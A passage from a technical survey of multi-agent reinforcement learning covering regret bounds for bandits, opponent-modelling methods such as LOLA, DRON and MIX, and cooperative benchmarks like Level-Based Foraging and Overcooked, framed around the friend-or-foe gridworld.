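p(i) = (1 − ε) w(i) / Σ w(j) + ε/K,

so a small share ε of its choices is spread evenly over all the arms. If it picks arm i and receives reward r, it sets

w(i) ← w(i) · exp(ε r / (K p(i))).

Dividing by p(i) makes up for boxes that the agent rarely opens. If it opens a box 10% of the time, a reward found there is multiplied by ten, so the credit the box receives per round matches, on average, the reward it holds.

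With ε tuned to the number of rounds T, Exp3's expected regret with K boxes is at most 2.63 √(T K ln K). For two boxes and 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.009 and the bound is about 310, or 0.03 per round. If a neutral placer fills the left box 70% of the time, Exp3 therefore earns at least 6,690 on average, compared with 5,000 for an agent that assumes a foe. One box is always full, so the better box is full in at least 5,000 rounds, and Exp3 earns at least 4,690 on average whatever the lists contain.

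A foe that watches the agent doesn't write its list in advance, but *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a bound of √(7 T K ln K) for Exp3 that also holds when the foe reacts to past choices. In this example the bound is about 312, so Exp3 gets close to the minimax value of 0.5 per round against any foe, without a label or advance knowledge of the payoffs.

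No algorithm can do much better in general. Auer and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some rewards cause an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 when T is at least K. This lower bound is only 7 in the example, but it grows with the square root of T, as the upper bound does.

### Doing well with random placers too

Regret can grow much more slowly when each box has fixed odds. With UCB1, it grows roughly with the logarithm of T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by ten but ln T by only 1.5. But UCB1 relies on the odds staying fixed, and an agent may not know whether they do.

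Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, introduced an algorithm called SAO that needs no advance notice. Its regret is of order √T for adversarial rewards and a power of ln T for random ones. Seldin and Slivkins followed in 2014 with an algorithm they described as practical for both settings, and *Tsallis-INF* (2018) presents one whose regret has the optimal order in each. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a version that is easy to state. It counts losses instead of rewards, so an empty box costs 1, and it estimates each box's total loss L(i) so far. In round t it chooses the probabilities p that minimise

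Σ p(i) L(i) − 4√t · Σ √p(i).

The first term pushes the agent towards the box with the lower loss. The second pushes it towards an even split, with a strength that grows with √t. If the left box is better by Δ per round, the difference in total losses grows in proportion to t, so the first term comes to outweigh the second. Ignoring noise in the estimates, the chance of opening the worse box falls to about 4/(Δ²t). With the 70% placer, Δ is 0.4, so by round 10,000 the agent opens the worse box roughly once in 400 rounds. Chances that shrink like 1/t add up to about ln T over T rounds, so regret is logarithmic. If an adversary keeps the two totals close, the agent's choices stay close to even, and the adversary has no habit to exploit.

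These results describe how fast regret grows, and the textbook's constants are large. For the 70% placer over 10,000 rounds, the textbook's logarithmic bound is about 6,500, which is more than the regret of 4,000 an agent would have if it opened the wrong box every time. The textbook's adversarial bound is 3,200, ten times the bound for Exp3. The actual regret may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't establish that for 10,000 rounds.

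Later work extends the approach. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) also covers random rewards that an adversary has partly corrupted, as when a placer mostly tosses its coin but sometimes moves the reward afterwards. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (2023) aims at a general construction. Other researchers have applied the idea to episodic MDPs, which are closer to gridworlds. The "both worlds" are the random and adversarial settings, which correspond roughly to the neutral placer and the foe. The bounds also hold with a friend, but they are much less useful there.

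### Low regret at half the reward

Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between two boxes for 10,000 rounds, and the placer is a friend that predicts each choice from the agent's past ones. The friend can't predict a coin, so it fills each box about half the time and the agent earns about 5,000. With the rewards placed as they were, opening the same box every round would also have earned about 5,000, so the agent has almost no regret. But if the agent had opened the left box every round, the friend would have kept filling it, and the agent would have earned almost 10,000.

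The error is in how ordinary regret compares the agent's total reward with that of a fixed action y. Let r_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the reward in round t, which may depend on all the agent's choices so far. Ordinary regret counts y's reward in that round as r_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, y), which keeps the agent's earlier choices unchanged. Arora and colleagues point out that this describes an odd situation in which the other party reacts to the agent's actual choices while the agent secretly plays y. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for ordinary regret when the adversary adapts.

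An agent can lower its regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose a placer empties both boxes whenever the agent opened left in the previous round. An agent that always opens left earns almost nothing, but its regret stays close to zero because the right box is empty too. Arora and colleagues say such an algorithm is only learning to make the alternatives look bad.

They propose policy regret instead:

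max_y Σ r_t(y, …, y) − E[Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_t)].

Policy regret compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by playing y from the start, including the other party's reaction to y. If the other party ignores the agent's past choices, the two kinds of regret are equal. The coin-tosser with a friend has a policy regret of about 5,000.

Policy regret has a blind spot of its own, though, when the agent faces a foe. For 10,000 rounds with placers that predict the agent from its past choices, the figures are approximately:

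| Placer | Agent | Reward | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | tosses a coin | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Friend | always left | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Foe | tosses a coin | 5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Foe | always left | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

An agent that always opens left against a foe has no policy regret, because always opening right would have earned nothing either. Ordinary regret detects this mistake but not the coin-tosser's mistake with the friend. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* examines whether an algorithm without policy regret must also have no ordinary regret, and the last row is a simple counterexample. Arora and colleagues allow stronger comparisons, such as with sequences that switch actions a limited number of times, but they compare against fixed sequences of actions, not randomised strategies. An agent needs to toss a coin when the foe can predict any fixed sequence.

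### When the other party never forgets

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every possible placer. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that looks only at the agent's first action. Suppose the agent opens left in the first round with probability one half. If it opens left, the adversary leaves both boxes empty in every later round, and if it opens right, the adversary fills both. The agent therefore has a one-half chance of earning nothing after the first round, whereas always opening right would earn a reward in every later round. Its expected policy regret is about half the number of rounds, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, and nothing it does after the first round changes that. Its ordinary regret is zero, because the two boxes always have the same contents.

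Exp3 is also vulnerable to a more ordinary-looking adversary that copies Exp3's calculations and sets each box's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 would open it. Exp3 drifts to opening each box half the time and loses one half per round. If the agent always opened the left box instead, the copied calculations would shift probability from the left box to the right, and the agent's loss would keep shrinking.

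Low policy regret becomes possible if the other party's memory is limited. An adversary with memory m reacts only to the agent's current action and its last m actions. Arora and colleagues have the agent choose a box with Exp3, open it for a batch of τ rounds, and then give Exp3 the average result as if it were a single round. Only the first m rounds of a batch can still reflect earlier choices. After that, the other party behaves as it would if the agent had always opened this box. If R(J) is the regret bound for J ordinary rounds, the policy regret is at most

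τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

for any τ larger than m. Long batches reduce the middle term, which is the cost of the other party's memory, but they give Exp3 fewer results to learn from. The best compromise makes policy regret grow with T^(2/3), faster than √T but still slowly enough that the average loss per round goes to zero.

The smoothing friend fits this result. When its weight *w* is 0.5 or less, the friend's prediction depends only on the agent's latest choice, so m is 1. With 10,000 rounds and batches of ten, policy regret is at most about 2,000, so the agent earns at least 8,000 on average. An ordinary regret bound guarantees only about 4,700. When *w* is 0.9, old choices always keep some influence, but opening the same box seven times in a row always makes the friend predict that box, which is all the proof requires. With m = 7 and batches of about 59 rounds, the bound on policy regret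 is roughly 3,640.

Unbatched Exp3 will probably do better with this friend than its regret bound guarantees, because the friend rewards any habit the agent forms.

Batching hurts the agent against a foe. A smoothing foe with *w* at 0.5 fills whichever box the agent didn't open last. The agent can find a reward in the first round of a batch, if it has just switched boxes, but finds nothing in the other nine. It earns at most 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, while plain Exp3 earns at least 4,690. The policy-regret bound still holds, but it is useless here because always opening the same box earns nothing. The choice between these two algorithms therefore depends on whether predictability will help or hurt the agent, which is the question the guarantees were supposed to avoid.

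The agent could try both kinds of behaviour. Arora and colleagues mention a 2006 analysis by de Farias and Megiddo that assumes an agent can measure the value of an action at any time by repeating it for long enough. The agent could test whole strategies the same way, by opening left for 100 rounds, opening right for 100, choosing by coin toss for 100, and then keeping whichever strategy earned the most. It would settle on one box with a friend and on the coin with a predicting foe, and would lose roughly 50 to 100 rewards through the testing. It would not identify the placer's attitude, but it would measure how that attitude affects its own reward. A foe that knew the plan could act as a friend for 300 rounds and then turn hostile. Littman warned in 1994 that an opponent can lead any agent that keeps adapting into a poor policy and then exploit it.

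## How do agents learn a model of another agent, and when does it help?

Against a foe that predicts the agent's actions by exponential smoothing, minimax-Q earns half of the available reward, while an agent that knows the foe's formula earns nearly all of it. An agent rarely knows the formula at the start, so it has to learn a model of the other agent while it plays. The simplest models are tables of counts. Richer ones use neural networks to compress what the agent has observed, and some predict how the other agent will learn. These models often raise the agent's reward, though sometimes the gain has little to do with better predictions.

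### Replacing the label with a forecast

To value a state, minimax-Q assumes the worst action by the opponent and Friend-Q assumes the best. Gallego and colleagues keep the same table of values Q(s, a, o) but take an average:

V(s) = max_a Σ p(o | s) Q(s, a, o).

The sum runs over the opponent's actions, and p(o | s) is the agent's forecast of what the opponent will do in state s. An MDP with an opponent's actions and such a forecast added is called a threatened Markov decision process. The agent usually takes the action with the highest average value and sometimes explores at random. If a placer fills the left box 70% of the time, an accurate forecast gives that box a value of 0.7, so the agent can choose correctly without being told that the placer is neutral.

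Gallego and colleagues prove that, for a fixed forecast, the update shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most γ times its previous value, so the usual convergence arguments apply. The proof doesn't cover a forecast that keeps changing because the opponent is learning, which is the case that motivates the method.

The agent can make its forecast by fictitious play, which makes it a level-1 reasoner because it treats the opponent as a level-0 player with fixed odds. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.8, its counts of past moves level off at a total of 1/(1 − λ) = 5, so the forecast mostly reflects about the last five rounds. This short memory has little effect on the average reward with a neutral placer. With the 70% placer, the forecast favours the wrong box in about one round in ten, which lowers the average reward from 0.70 to about 0.66.

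A level-2 agent instead predicts what a level-1 opponent would do. It keeps a second Q table for the opponent and counts its own past moves, because a level-1 opponent would use those counts to predict it. After each round, it updates the opponent's table, uses it to find the opponent's best action, and takes that action as its prediction when updating its own table. The agent can't see the opponent's rewards, so it assumes they are the negative of its own.

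### Level-1 and level-2 agents against the foe

Gallego and colleagues tried these agents on the friend-or-foe task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with a foe as the placer. One box gives 50 and the other takes 50 away, so an agent that tosses a coin averages zero. In a version without a grid, the agents picked boxes for 5,000 episodes:

| Agent | Average reward against the foe |
|---|---|
| Plain Q-learner | negative, the foe exploits it |
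| Level-1 with forgetting | about 0 |
| Level-2 | positive |

In the grid version, the agent had to walk to a box, with a penalty of 1 per step, and training lasted 15,000 episodes. The level-2 agent again earned a positive reward, and the plain Q-learner lost even more than before because of the step penalties. The foe in these tests follows a smoothing formula instead of learning a Q table, so the level-2 agent's model of it was wrong in detail, but it was close enough to predict where the reward would be. Changing the foe's assumed rewards from ±50 to ±1, or to 1 and 0, made no qualitative difference.

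Gallego and colleagues describe the level-1 agent as having learned an optimal stationary policy, because it earns the same reward as an agent that tosses a coin. But apart from exploration, its recent counts determine its choices, and its success depends on how fast the foe's own estimate changes. With no exploration and λ = 0.8, the level-1 agent eventually wins one round in three against a smoothing foe with *w* = 0.5, and it can settle into winning three in five when *w* = 0.9. Tossing a coin would win half the rounds in both cases. The level-1 result is therefore specific to this pairing, and the agent has no protection against a foe that predicts better.

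The level-2 agent has a more serious limitation, because it assumes that the other agent's gain is its own loss, and Gallego and colleagues tested it only against the foe. It would probably do badly with a friend. It would expect the reward in the box it has opened less often lately, but a friend would put the reward in the other box, so the agent would usually open the wrong one. The level-1 agent would do well with a friend, since it follows the reward to a box and the friend keeps filling that box. So the level-2 agent, which has the more sophisticated model, also depends more on knowing in advance whom it faces.

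The same paper includes repeated matrix games that show when the extra level of reasoning helps. In the game of chicken, a player that dares while the other yields gets 1 and the other gets −2, but if both dare, each gets −4. A level-1 agent reached its preferred outcome against a plain Q-learner. WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that learns quickly when it is losing and slowly when it is winning, exploited the level-1 agent, but a level-2 agent beat it. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) later extended this work to several opponents and to deep networks. It also let the agent average over several models of an adversary instead of committing to one level of reasoning.

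### One step of memory

An opponent model also depends on what the agent can remember. In the prisoner's dilemma, the level-1 agent had to remember the previous round to cooperate with tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. Without memory, the agent forecasts a single probability that tit-for-tat will cooperate. Defecting earns exactly 1 more in the current round whatever that probability is, so the agent defects, and tit-for-tat defects in return.

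If the state includes both agents' last moves, the agent can learn that the other defects after it does. Gallego and colleagues discount each later round by a factor of 0.96. Starting from mutual cooperation, continuing to cooperate is worth −1/0.04 = −25, while defecting from then on is worth −2 × 0.96/0.04 = −48.

Longer memories quickly need too many tables, as the two-box game did with ten rounds. Gallego and colleagues suggest splitting the forecast into a weighted sum,

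p(b_t | a_{t−1}, b_{t−1}, s_t) = w₁ p(b_t | a_{t−1}) + w₂ p(b_t | b_{t−1}) + w₃ p(b_t | s_t),

where a and b are the agent's and the opponent's moves. Each remembered move then adds one small table instead of multiplying the number of tables. The price is that the forecast can miss rules that depend on a combination, such as "repeat the last move only if it won".

The friend-or-foe comparison in the version without a grid also left out a Q-learner with memory, so it can't establish that level-2 reasoning was necessary for the gain. The plain Q-learner had only one state and couldn't condition on its own last choice. A Q-learner that could do so could learn to switch boxes every time against a smoothing foe with *w* = 0.5, which fills whichever box the agent didn't open last. It would win nearly every round without a second Q table or any model of an opponent.

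### Learning a summary of the opponent

Counts work when there are only a few states and actions. In larger worlds, researchers train a neural network to turn the agent's observations of the other player into an embedding, a short list of numbers that the policy takes as an extra input. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents an early design, the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON). DRON adds a second network to a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The second network receives hand-picked features of the opponent, such as how often it has made each kind of move and, in a soccer game, how often the agent has lost the ball to it.

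One version of DRON joins the two networks' outputs into one list. The other has several "expert" networks that each estimate the value of every action, and uses the opponent features to weight them:

Q(s, a) = Σ w_i Q_i(s, a).

This has the same form as the average over a forecast in a threatened MDP, but the weights w_i don't have to match the probability of any real action, because training adjusts them only to improve the reward estimates.

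The test was a soccer game on a 6 × 9 grid, adapted from Littman's. Before each game, a scripted opponent chose at random whether to attack or defend. A win scored 1, a loss −1, and a game without a goal in 100 steps scored 0. The last column below is the plain average of the two scores.

| Agent | Against attacker | Against defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN trained on attackers only | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.689 |
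| DQN trained on defenders only | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.116 |
| DQN trained on both | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| DRON, joined outputs | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.684 |
| DRON, weighted experts | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.678 |

DRON clearly beats the DQN trained on the same mixture, and its scores varied much less during training. Its advantage seems to come mainly from learning a good general policy more reliably, though the paper concludes that DRON identifies the opponent's strategy and responds to it. There was very little to gain from telling the opponents apart. An agent that always knew which opponent it faced, and switched between the two specialised policies, would average 0.701, only 0.012 more than the DQN trained only on attackers. That DQN has no opponent model, yet it averages slightly more than either version of DRON. Giving DRON the opponent's true type as an extra training signal helped the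 joined version slightly and the expert version not at all, which also fits the general-policy explanation.

DRON needs a person to choose the features, and it needs to see what the opponent does. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) removed both requirements with Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM). During training, a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, turns the agent's own observations and actions into an embedding. A decoder learns to reconstruct the other agent's observation and action from that embedding. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder and plays using only what it can see for itself. Agents with LIAM generally received more reward than agents trained with the same learning algorithm without it, and in some cases about as much as an idealised agent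 that could see the other's full behaviour throughout.

### Which prediction should the embedding contain?

LIAM learns to predict two fixed targets, the other agent's observation and action. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best target depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is the next move, while in chess predicting positions several moves ahead helps more. The paper's method, Mixer of Intention eXperts (MIX), trains four recurrent encoders on different targets: the opponents' next actions, their current observations, the state a few steps ahead, and the agent's own future rewards. A gate blends the four embeddings into one, using weights learned together with the policy.

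The reward target is new. Given the agent's observation at one moment, the encoder learns to pick out the total reward that followed it from a batch that also contains totals from other moments. Each total covers 2 to 10 steps, depending on the game. This encourages the embedding to keep information that helps predict reward and drop the rest. It resembles Ortega and Legg's definition of attitude, which also depends only on how the other party affects the agent's payoff. But the embedding predicts the agent's future reward and doesn't indicate whether the other party is reacting to the agent.

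Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with three other opponent-modelling methods, including LIAM, and with an agent that had no opponent model, in four games. In a simplified poker game, each episode contained 33 to 50 hands against the same player, which gave the agent time to learn that player's habits. In a predator-prey game, the agent earned 1 for touching exactly one of three predators and lost 1 for touching several, and it could see only nearby predators. The other two games were Level-Based Foraging, a gridworld about collecting food, and a football scenario with six opponents. MIX matched or beat the alternatives in nearly all settings, and its lead was clearest in predator-prey and football. The gaps between methods were generally larger when the opponents' strategies were more varied.

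Training an opponent model to predict the wrong thing can leave an agent worse off than having no opponent model. OMG, which predicts a future state of the game, did about as well as MIX in some versions of Level-Based Foraging. In the predator-prey game against the least varied opponents, it did worse than the agent without an opponent model, probably because it had to predict parts of the world that the agent couldn't see. When Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues gave the policy just one of MIX's four embeddings, each did badly in at least one game. Predicting rewards worked best in predator-prey and foraging but worked poorly in poker, where the hidden card matters and predicting the opponent's observation worked best. In the full system, each encoder generally supplied 10% to 45% of the influence on the blended embedding.

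MIX has more parameters than the other methods and four extra training tasks, either of which could have raised its scores. But it still did better than a single encoder of the same total size trained on all four tasks, and better than an agent that received the four embeddings side by side without the gate. It also kept its lead over the other methods when they had the same number of parameters. MIX adds fairly little computing time. Training on predator-prey took 4.32 hours, compared with 3.18 hours without an opponent model, and each decision took 5.18 milliseconds instead of 1.83.

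The results also suggest that an opponent model can help even when the agent sees the whole board. MIX beat the agent without a model in football and foraging, where nothing is hidden, and in a version of predator-prey with all predators visible. Seeing where the opponents are doesn't reveal what policy they follow. The agent without a model also had no memory, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because a recurrent agent with a single encoder did no better in the fully visible predator-prey game.

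The tests with held-out opponents are a little weaker than they sound. In poker, the second player's strategies fall into regions, and the same reply wins against every strategy in a region. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues drew one held-out opponent from each region, so an agent may often have needed only a reply that it had already learned. The opponents' policies also stayed fixed in all four games. MIX estimates which of many fixed policies it is facing and does not account for an opponent that learns from the encounter.

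### Predicting how the other agent will learn

Most learning agents treat the other's policy as fixed while they improve their own. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a rule, LOLA, that takes the other agent's next learning step into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂ is the step a naive opponent would take, and η is the size of that step. For small steps this gives

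θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is the agent's own step size. The middle term is ordinary learning. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ describes how a change in the opponent's policy would affect the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how a change in the agent's policy would redirect the opponent's learning. Together they push the agent towards behaviour that teaches the opponent something useful to the agent.

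In the two-box game, let p be the probability that the agent opens left and q the probability that the placer fills left, so that V₁ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Then ∇₂V₁ is 2p − 1. A friend has the same payoff as the agent, so ∇₁∇₂V₂ is 2 and the last term is proportional to 2(2p − 1). If the agent leans left, this term pushes it further left and makes it easier to predict. With a foe, the sign flips and the term pulls the agent back towards an even split. With a neutral placer, the term is zero. LOLA therefore pushes the agent towards predictable choices with a friend and random ones with a foe, but only because the rule includes V₂ and so gives the agent the placer's goal.

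Foerster and colleagues found this pattern in matching pennies, a zero-sum game with the same structure as the two-box game with a foe. Across 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents reached the even split 98.8% of the time, while pairs of naive learners never did. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it scored −1.28 and the naive learner scored −1.54. Both did better than naive learners did against each other, and the LOLA agent gained more.

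The Coin Game extends this to a grid. A red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours, and an agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up. If the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Each agent gains by taking every coin, but if both do so, they average zero points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. If a share c of the coins match the taker's colour, the pair gains an average of 2c − 1 points per coin. This is about 0.6 for LOLA agents, 0 for naive learners and 1 for perfect cooperation.

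These agents had direct access to each other's network parameters, which is unrealistic outside a simulation. When they had to infer the parameters from observed behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%, or 0.2 points per coin, and two thirds of the benefit disappeared. Foerster and colleagues explain that many different network weights produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't recover the actual ones, and the errors make its prediction of the other agent's learning step less accurate.

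LOLA also assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Foerster and colleagues tested whether an agent could do better by modelling its opponent as a LOLA learner. In the prisoner's dilemma it did worse, earning −1.17 against a LOLA agent, while an ordinary LOLA agent earned −1.04. The researchers left open whether an adversary could exploit LOLA by searching more widely than these gradient methods do.

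Later work on opponent shaping builds on LOLA's demonstration that self-interested agents can cooperate by anticipating each other's learning, but it has moved away from requiring an agent to know its opponent's parameters. In the latest version of their paper, Gallego and colleagues describe four successors. POLA (2022) changes the form of the update but still needs the opponent's parameters. M-FOS (2022) learns how to influence others by playing through many opponents' learning histories. LOQA (2024) assumes that the opponent is a Q-learner that tends to choose actions with higher values, and advantage alignment (2025) brings these methods into a common framework. The sequence models of Weis and colleagues (2026) go further because they have no built-in learning rule for the opponent.

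### Predicting a hidden goal

The most detailed evidence on when an opponent model helps comes from Petran and Edelkamp, who built a foraging game to study this question. The game has two 11 × 11 maps, a dense one with five pieces of food close together in the centre and a sparse one with seven spread out behind walls. Each piece is worth 1 point, which the agents split if they arrive together. The maps are symmetric, so an equal share is worth 2.5 points on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one. Fog hides everything beyond a radius of either 2 or 5 cells, and the agents can't see through walls.

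Petran and Edelkamp's opponent model reads up to 50 past observations, along with the changes between them, and outputs a heatmap of the rival's likely destination. The Q-network receives this heatmap as an extra layer alongside the map of walls and food. When they trained both networks together from scratch, the early heatmaps were noise, and the Q-network permanently learned to ignore them. They therefore trained the opponent model first, on recorded games between scripted players. The baseline was the same Q-network without the heatmap.

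Both agents trained against a forager that heads for the nearest food and gives up on it if the learner seems closer. On the sparse map, the agent with the opponent model earned 95% of an equal share in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, while the baseline earned 77% and 88%. These figures come from runs where the Q-network learned from three rewards at a time, which made training stable.

When the Q-network learned from one reward at a time, the baseline often failed to train well. On the sparse map, one of its thick-fog runs collapsed, and all three of its thin-fog runs finished at 37 to 46% of an equal share. The agent with the opponent model never collapsed. On the dense map, both agents came close to an equal share whenever training went well, because losing one piece of food matters little when another is nearby.

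Petran and Edelkamp then tested the trained agents, without further learning, against two other opponents. One was a forager that picks a random piece of food and commits to it. The learner's policy had never met it, although the opponent model had seen its kind in the recorded games. The other was a tracker that ignores the fog and races to the food nearest the learner in order to block it. They also repeated every test with the heatmap set to zero. For the sparse map with stable training, the lead over the baseline in points was:

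| Opponent | Vision radius | Lead with heatmap | Lead with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training forager | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Training forager | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| New forager | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| New forager | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The lead carries over to the new forager, although in thick fog it varied so much between the three runs (a standard deviation of 0.31) that it could be chance. Against the tracker, the lead almost disappears. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that a forager's movements reveal its destination, a fact about the world that the fog hides, while a tracker's destination depends on where the learner is, which the learner already knows.

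Blanking the heatmap removes the whole lead in five of the six rows. Against the training forager, the agent's own score drops from 3.33 to 2.23 in thick fog, but only from 3.50 to 3.02 in thin fog. The policy evidently relied on the heatmap, and more so when visibility was lower. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that part of the drop may come from feeding the network an unfamiliar input of zeros.

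In the runs with unstable training, by contrast, the agent with the opponent model kept a lead of 0.28 to 0.92 points over the baseline on the sparse map even when its heatmap was blanked. Against the tracker in thick fog, the lead was 0.52 with or without the heatmap. The opponent model had helped the agent learn a better policy during training, and the agent no longer needed the predictions to play well. DRON's soccer results suggest a similar benefit. An evaluator who sees only the final scores could easily mistake this training benefit for skill at predicting the opponent during play.

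A simpler aid can also replace part of the prediction, and nearly all of it when the fog is thin. Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a record of estimated food and opponent positions, which the agents updated at each sighting. Averaged over stable and unstable training on the sparse map, the lead against the training forager fell from 0.96 to 0.04 points in thin fog and from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog.

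A prediction of another agent improves a learner's decisions only if its policy can't already work out the same thing from its other inputs. This explains why the tracker result differs from the friend-or-foe test, where modelling the foe helped even though the foe's choice depended only on the agent. A learner in the foraging game observes its own position, which is what the tracker follows. The plain Q-learner in the friend-or-foe test had no record of its own past choices, which the foe used to predict it.

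Petran and Edelkamp's baseline has the same capacity and current view as the agent with the opponent model, but it doesn't receive the history that the heatmap summarises. They acknowledge that the more stable training may come from this history and not from the predicted goals. A baseline that received the same 50 observations but wasn't trained to predict goals would help separate the two explanations.

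## Which other small environments test cooperation and exploitation?

In the friend-or-foe rooms of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent only has to choose between two boxes. In other test environments, it may need a partner to lift food, cook soup or tell it where to look, and that partner may be clumsy, selfish or dishonest. These tasks are closer to real cooperation, but a bad score can have many causes, and usually nobody knows what the best possible play is.

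### Food that takes two to lift

In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid collecting food, and every agent and piece of food has a level. Agents next to a piece of food can collect it if their levels add up to at least the food's level (*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020). In the version that Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues used, two agents see the whole 9 × 9 grid and have 50 steps to collect five pieces. The reward for each piece is its level divided by the total level of all the food, and the agents who collect it split that reward in proportion to their own levels.

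Suppose the players have levels 1 and 2, and the food has levels 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 10. Either player can collect a level-1 piece alone for a reward of 0.1, so they compete for those. A level-3 piece requires both players and gives 0.1 to the weaker one and 0.2 to the stronger. The weaker player gets the same reward for helping with a level-3 piece as for taking a level-1 piece alone, so it has little reason to help until the easy food is gone. Each player is thus the other's rival for some pieces and necessary partner for others, although its own goal never changes. To score well, an agent has to predict which piece the other is heading for and decide whether to join it or go elsewhere.

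Researchers can change how much the players need each other. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the game mixed cooperative-competitive, but includes a variant in which every piece of food needs all the agents at once. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes the game as fully cooperative, with rare rewards as its main difficulty. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also enforces cooperation and lets each agent see only the 3 × 3 cells around it, on grids with up to six agents. Scores from these versions measure different abilities. When agents must always collect food together, they mainly have to find each other and agree on a target, and they never have to decide whether to compete.

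The players' rewards add up to 1 when they collect all the food, so an evaluator knows the highest possible team score. The best score for one player still depends on what the other does.

### Kitchens with a shared reward

Overcooked is purely cooperative. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from a video game about cooking. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, scoop the soup into a dish and serve it. Both then receive 20 points. The agent sees the whole kitchen. The five layouts include a cramped one where the cooks easily collide and one where neither can serve a soup without the other's help.

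Neither cook can gain at the other's expense, so the test has no foes. It measures whether an agent can work with a partner whose habits it doesn't know. The standard training method, self-play, has the agent practise with copies of itself, and it has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues explain why this success may not carry over to cooperative games. In a zero-sum game, an agent that plans for the best possible opponent can only gain when the opponent makes a mistake. In their example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. When the players share a reward, an agent that relies on a perfect partner loses when the partner makes a mistake. In the matching example, it expects 8 points and gets 1.

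To test this, Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained two sets of neural networks to imitate them. One set served as training partners, and the other was held out to stand in for people during testing. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with these human proxies they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. Agents trained with the first set of imitators did much better with the proxies. The researchers also computed near-optimal play with a known proxy, but this was feasible in only two kitchens.

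Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with imitators scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. The type of agent had a significant effect overall (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the advantage over plain self-play was significant at p = 0.01. The gap was smaller than with the proxies. They suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxies couldn't do. In one kitchen, for example, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one.

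The study accidentally included some obstructive partners. Many participants made little attempt to cook, and instead watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. The researchers removed these games, along with some faulty recordings. When they kept the uncooperative games in, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance, at p = 0.06. Removing them was reasonable for a study of teamwork, but it leaves open how the agents would cope with a partner who isn't trying to cooperate.

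Later work has mostly tried to give agents more varied training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen where the cooks have to agree on a direction. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only CoMeDi, the paper's own method for producing partners with different conventions, exceeded that (p = 0.045). *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports failures in the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. When people placed plates on several counters, the agents stalled even in the simplest kitchen, where either cook can do every step. Some stood in corners, while others kept picking up an onion and putting it down. The agents that had trained with imitators of people also stalled.

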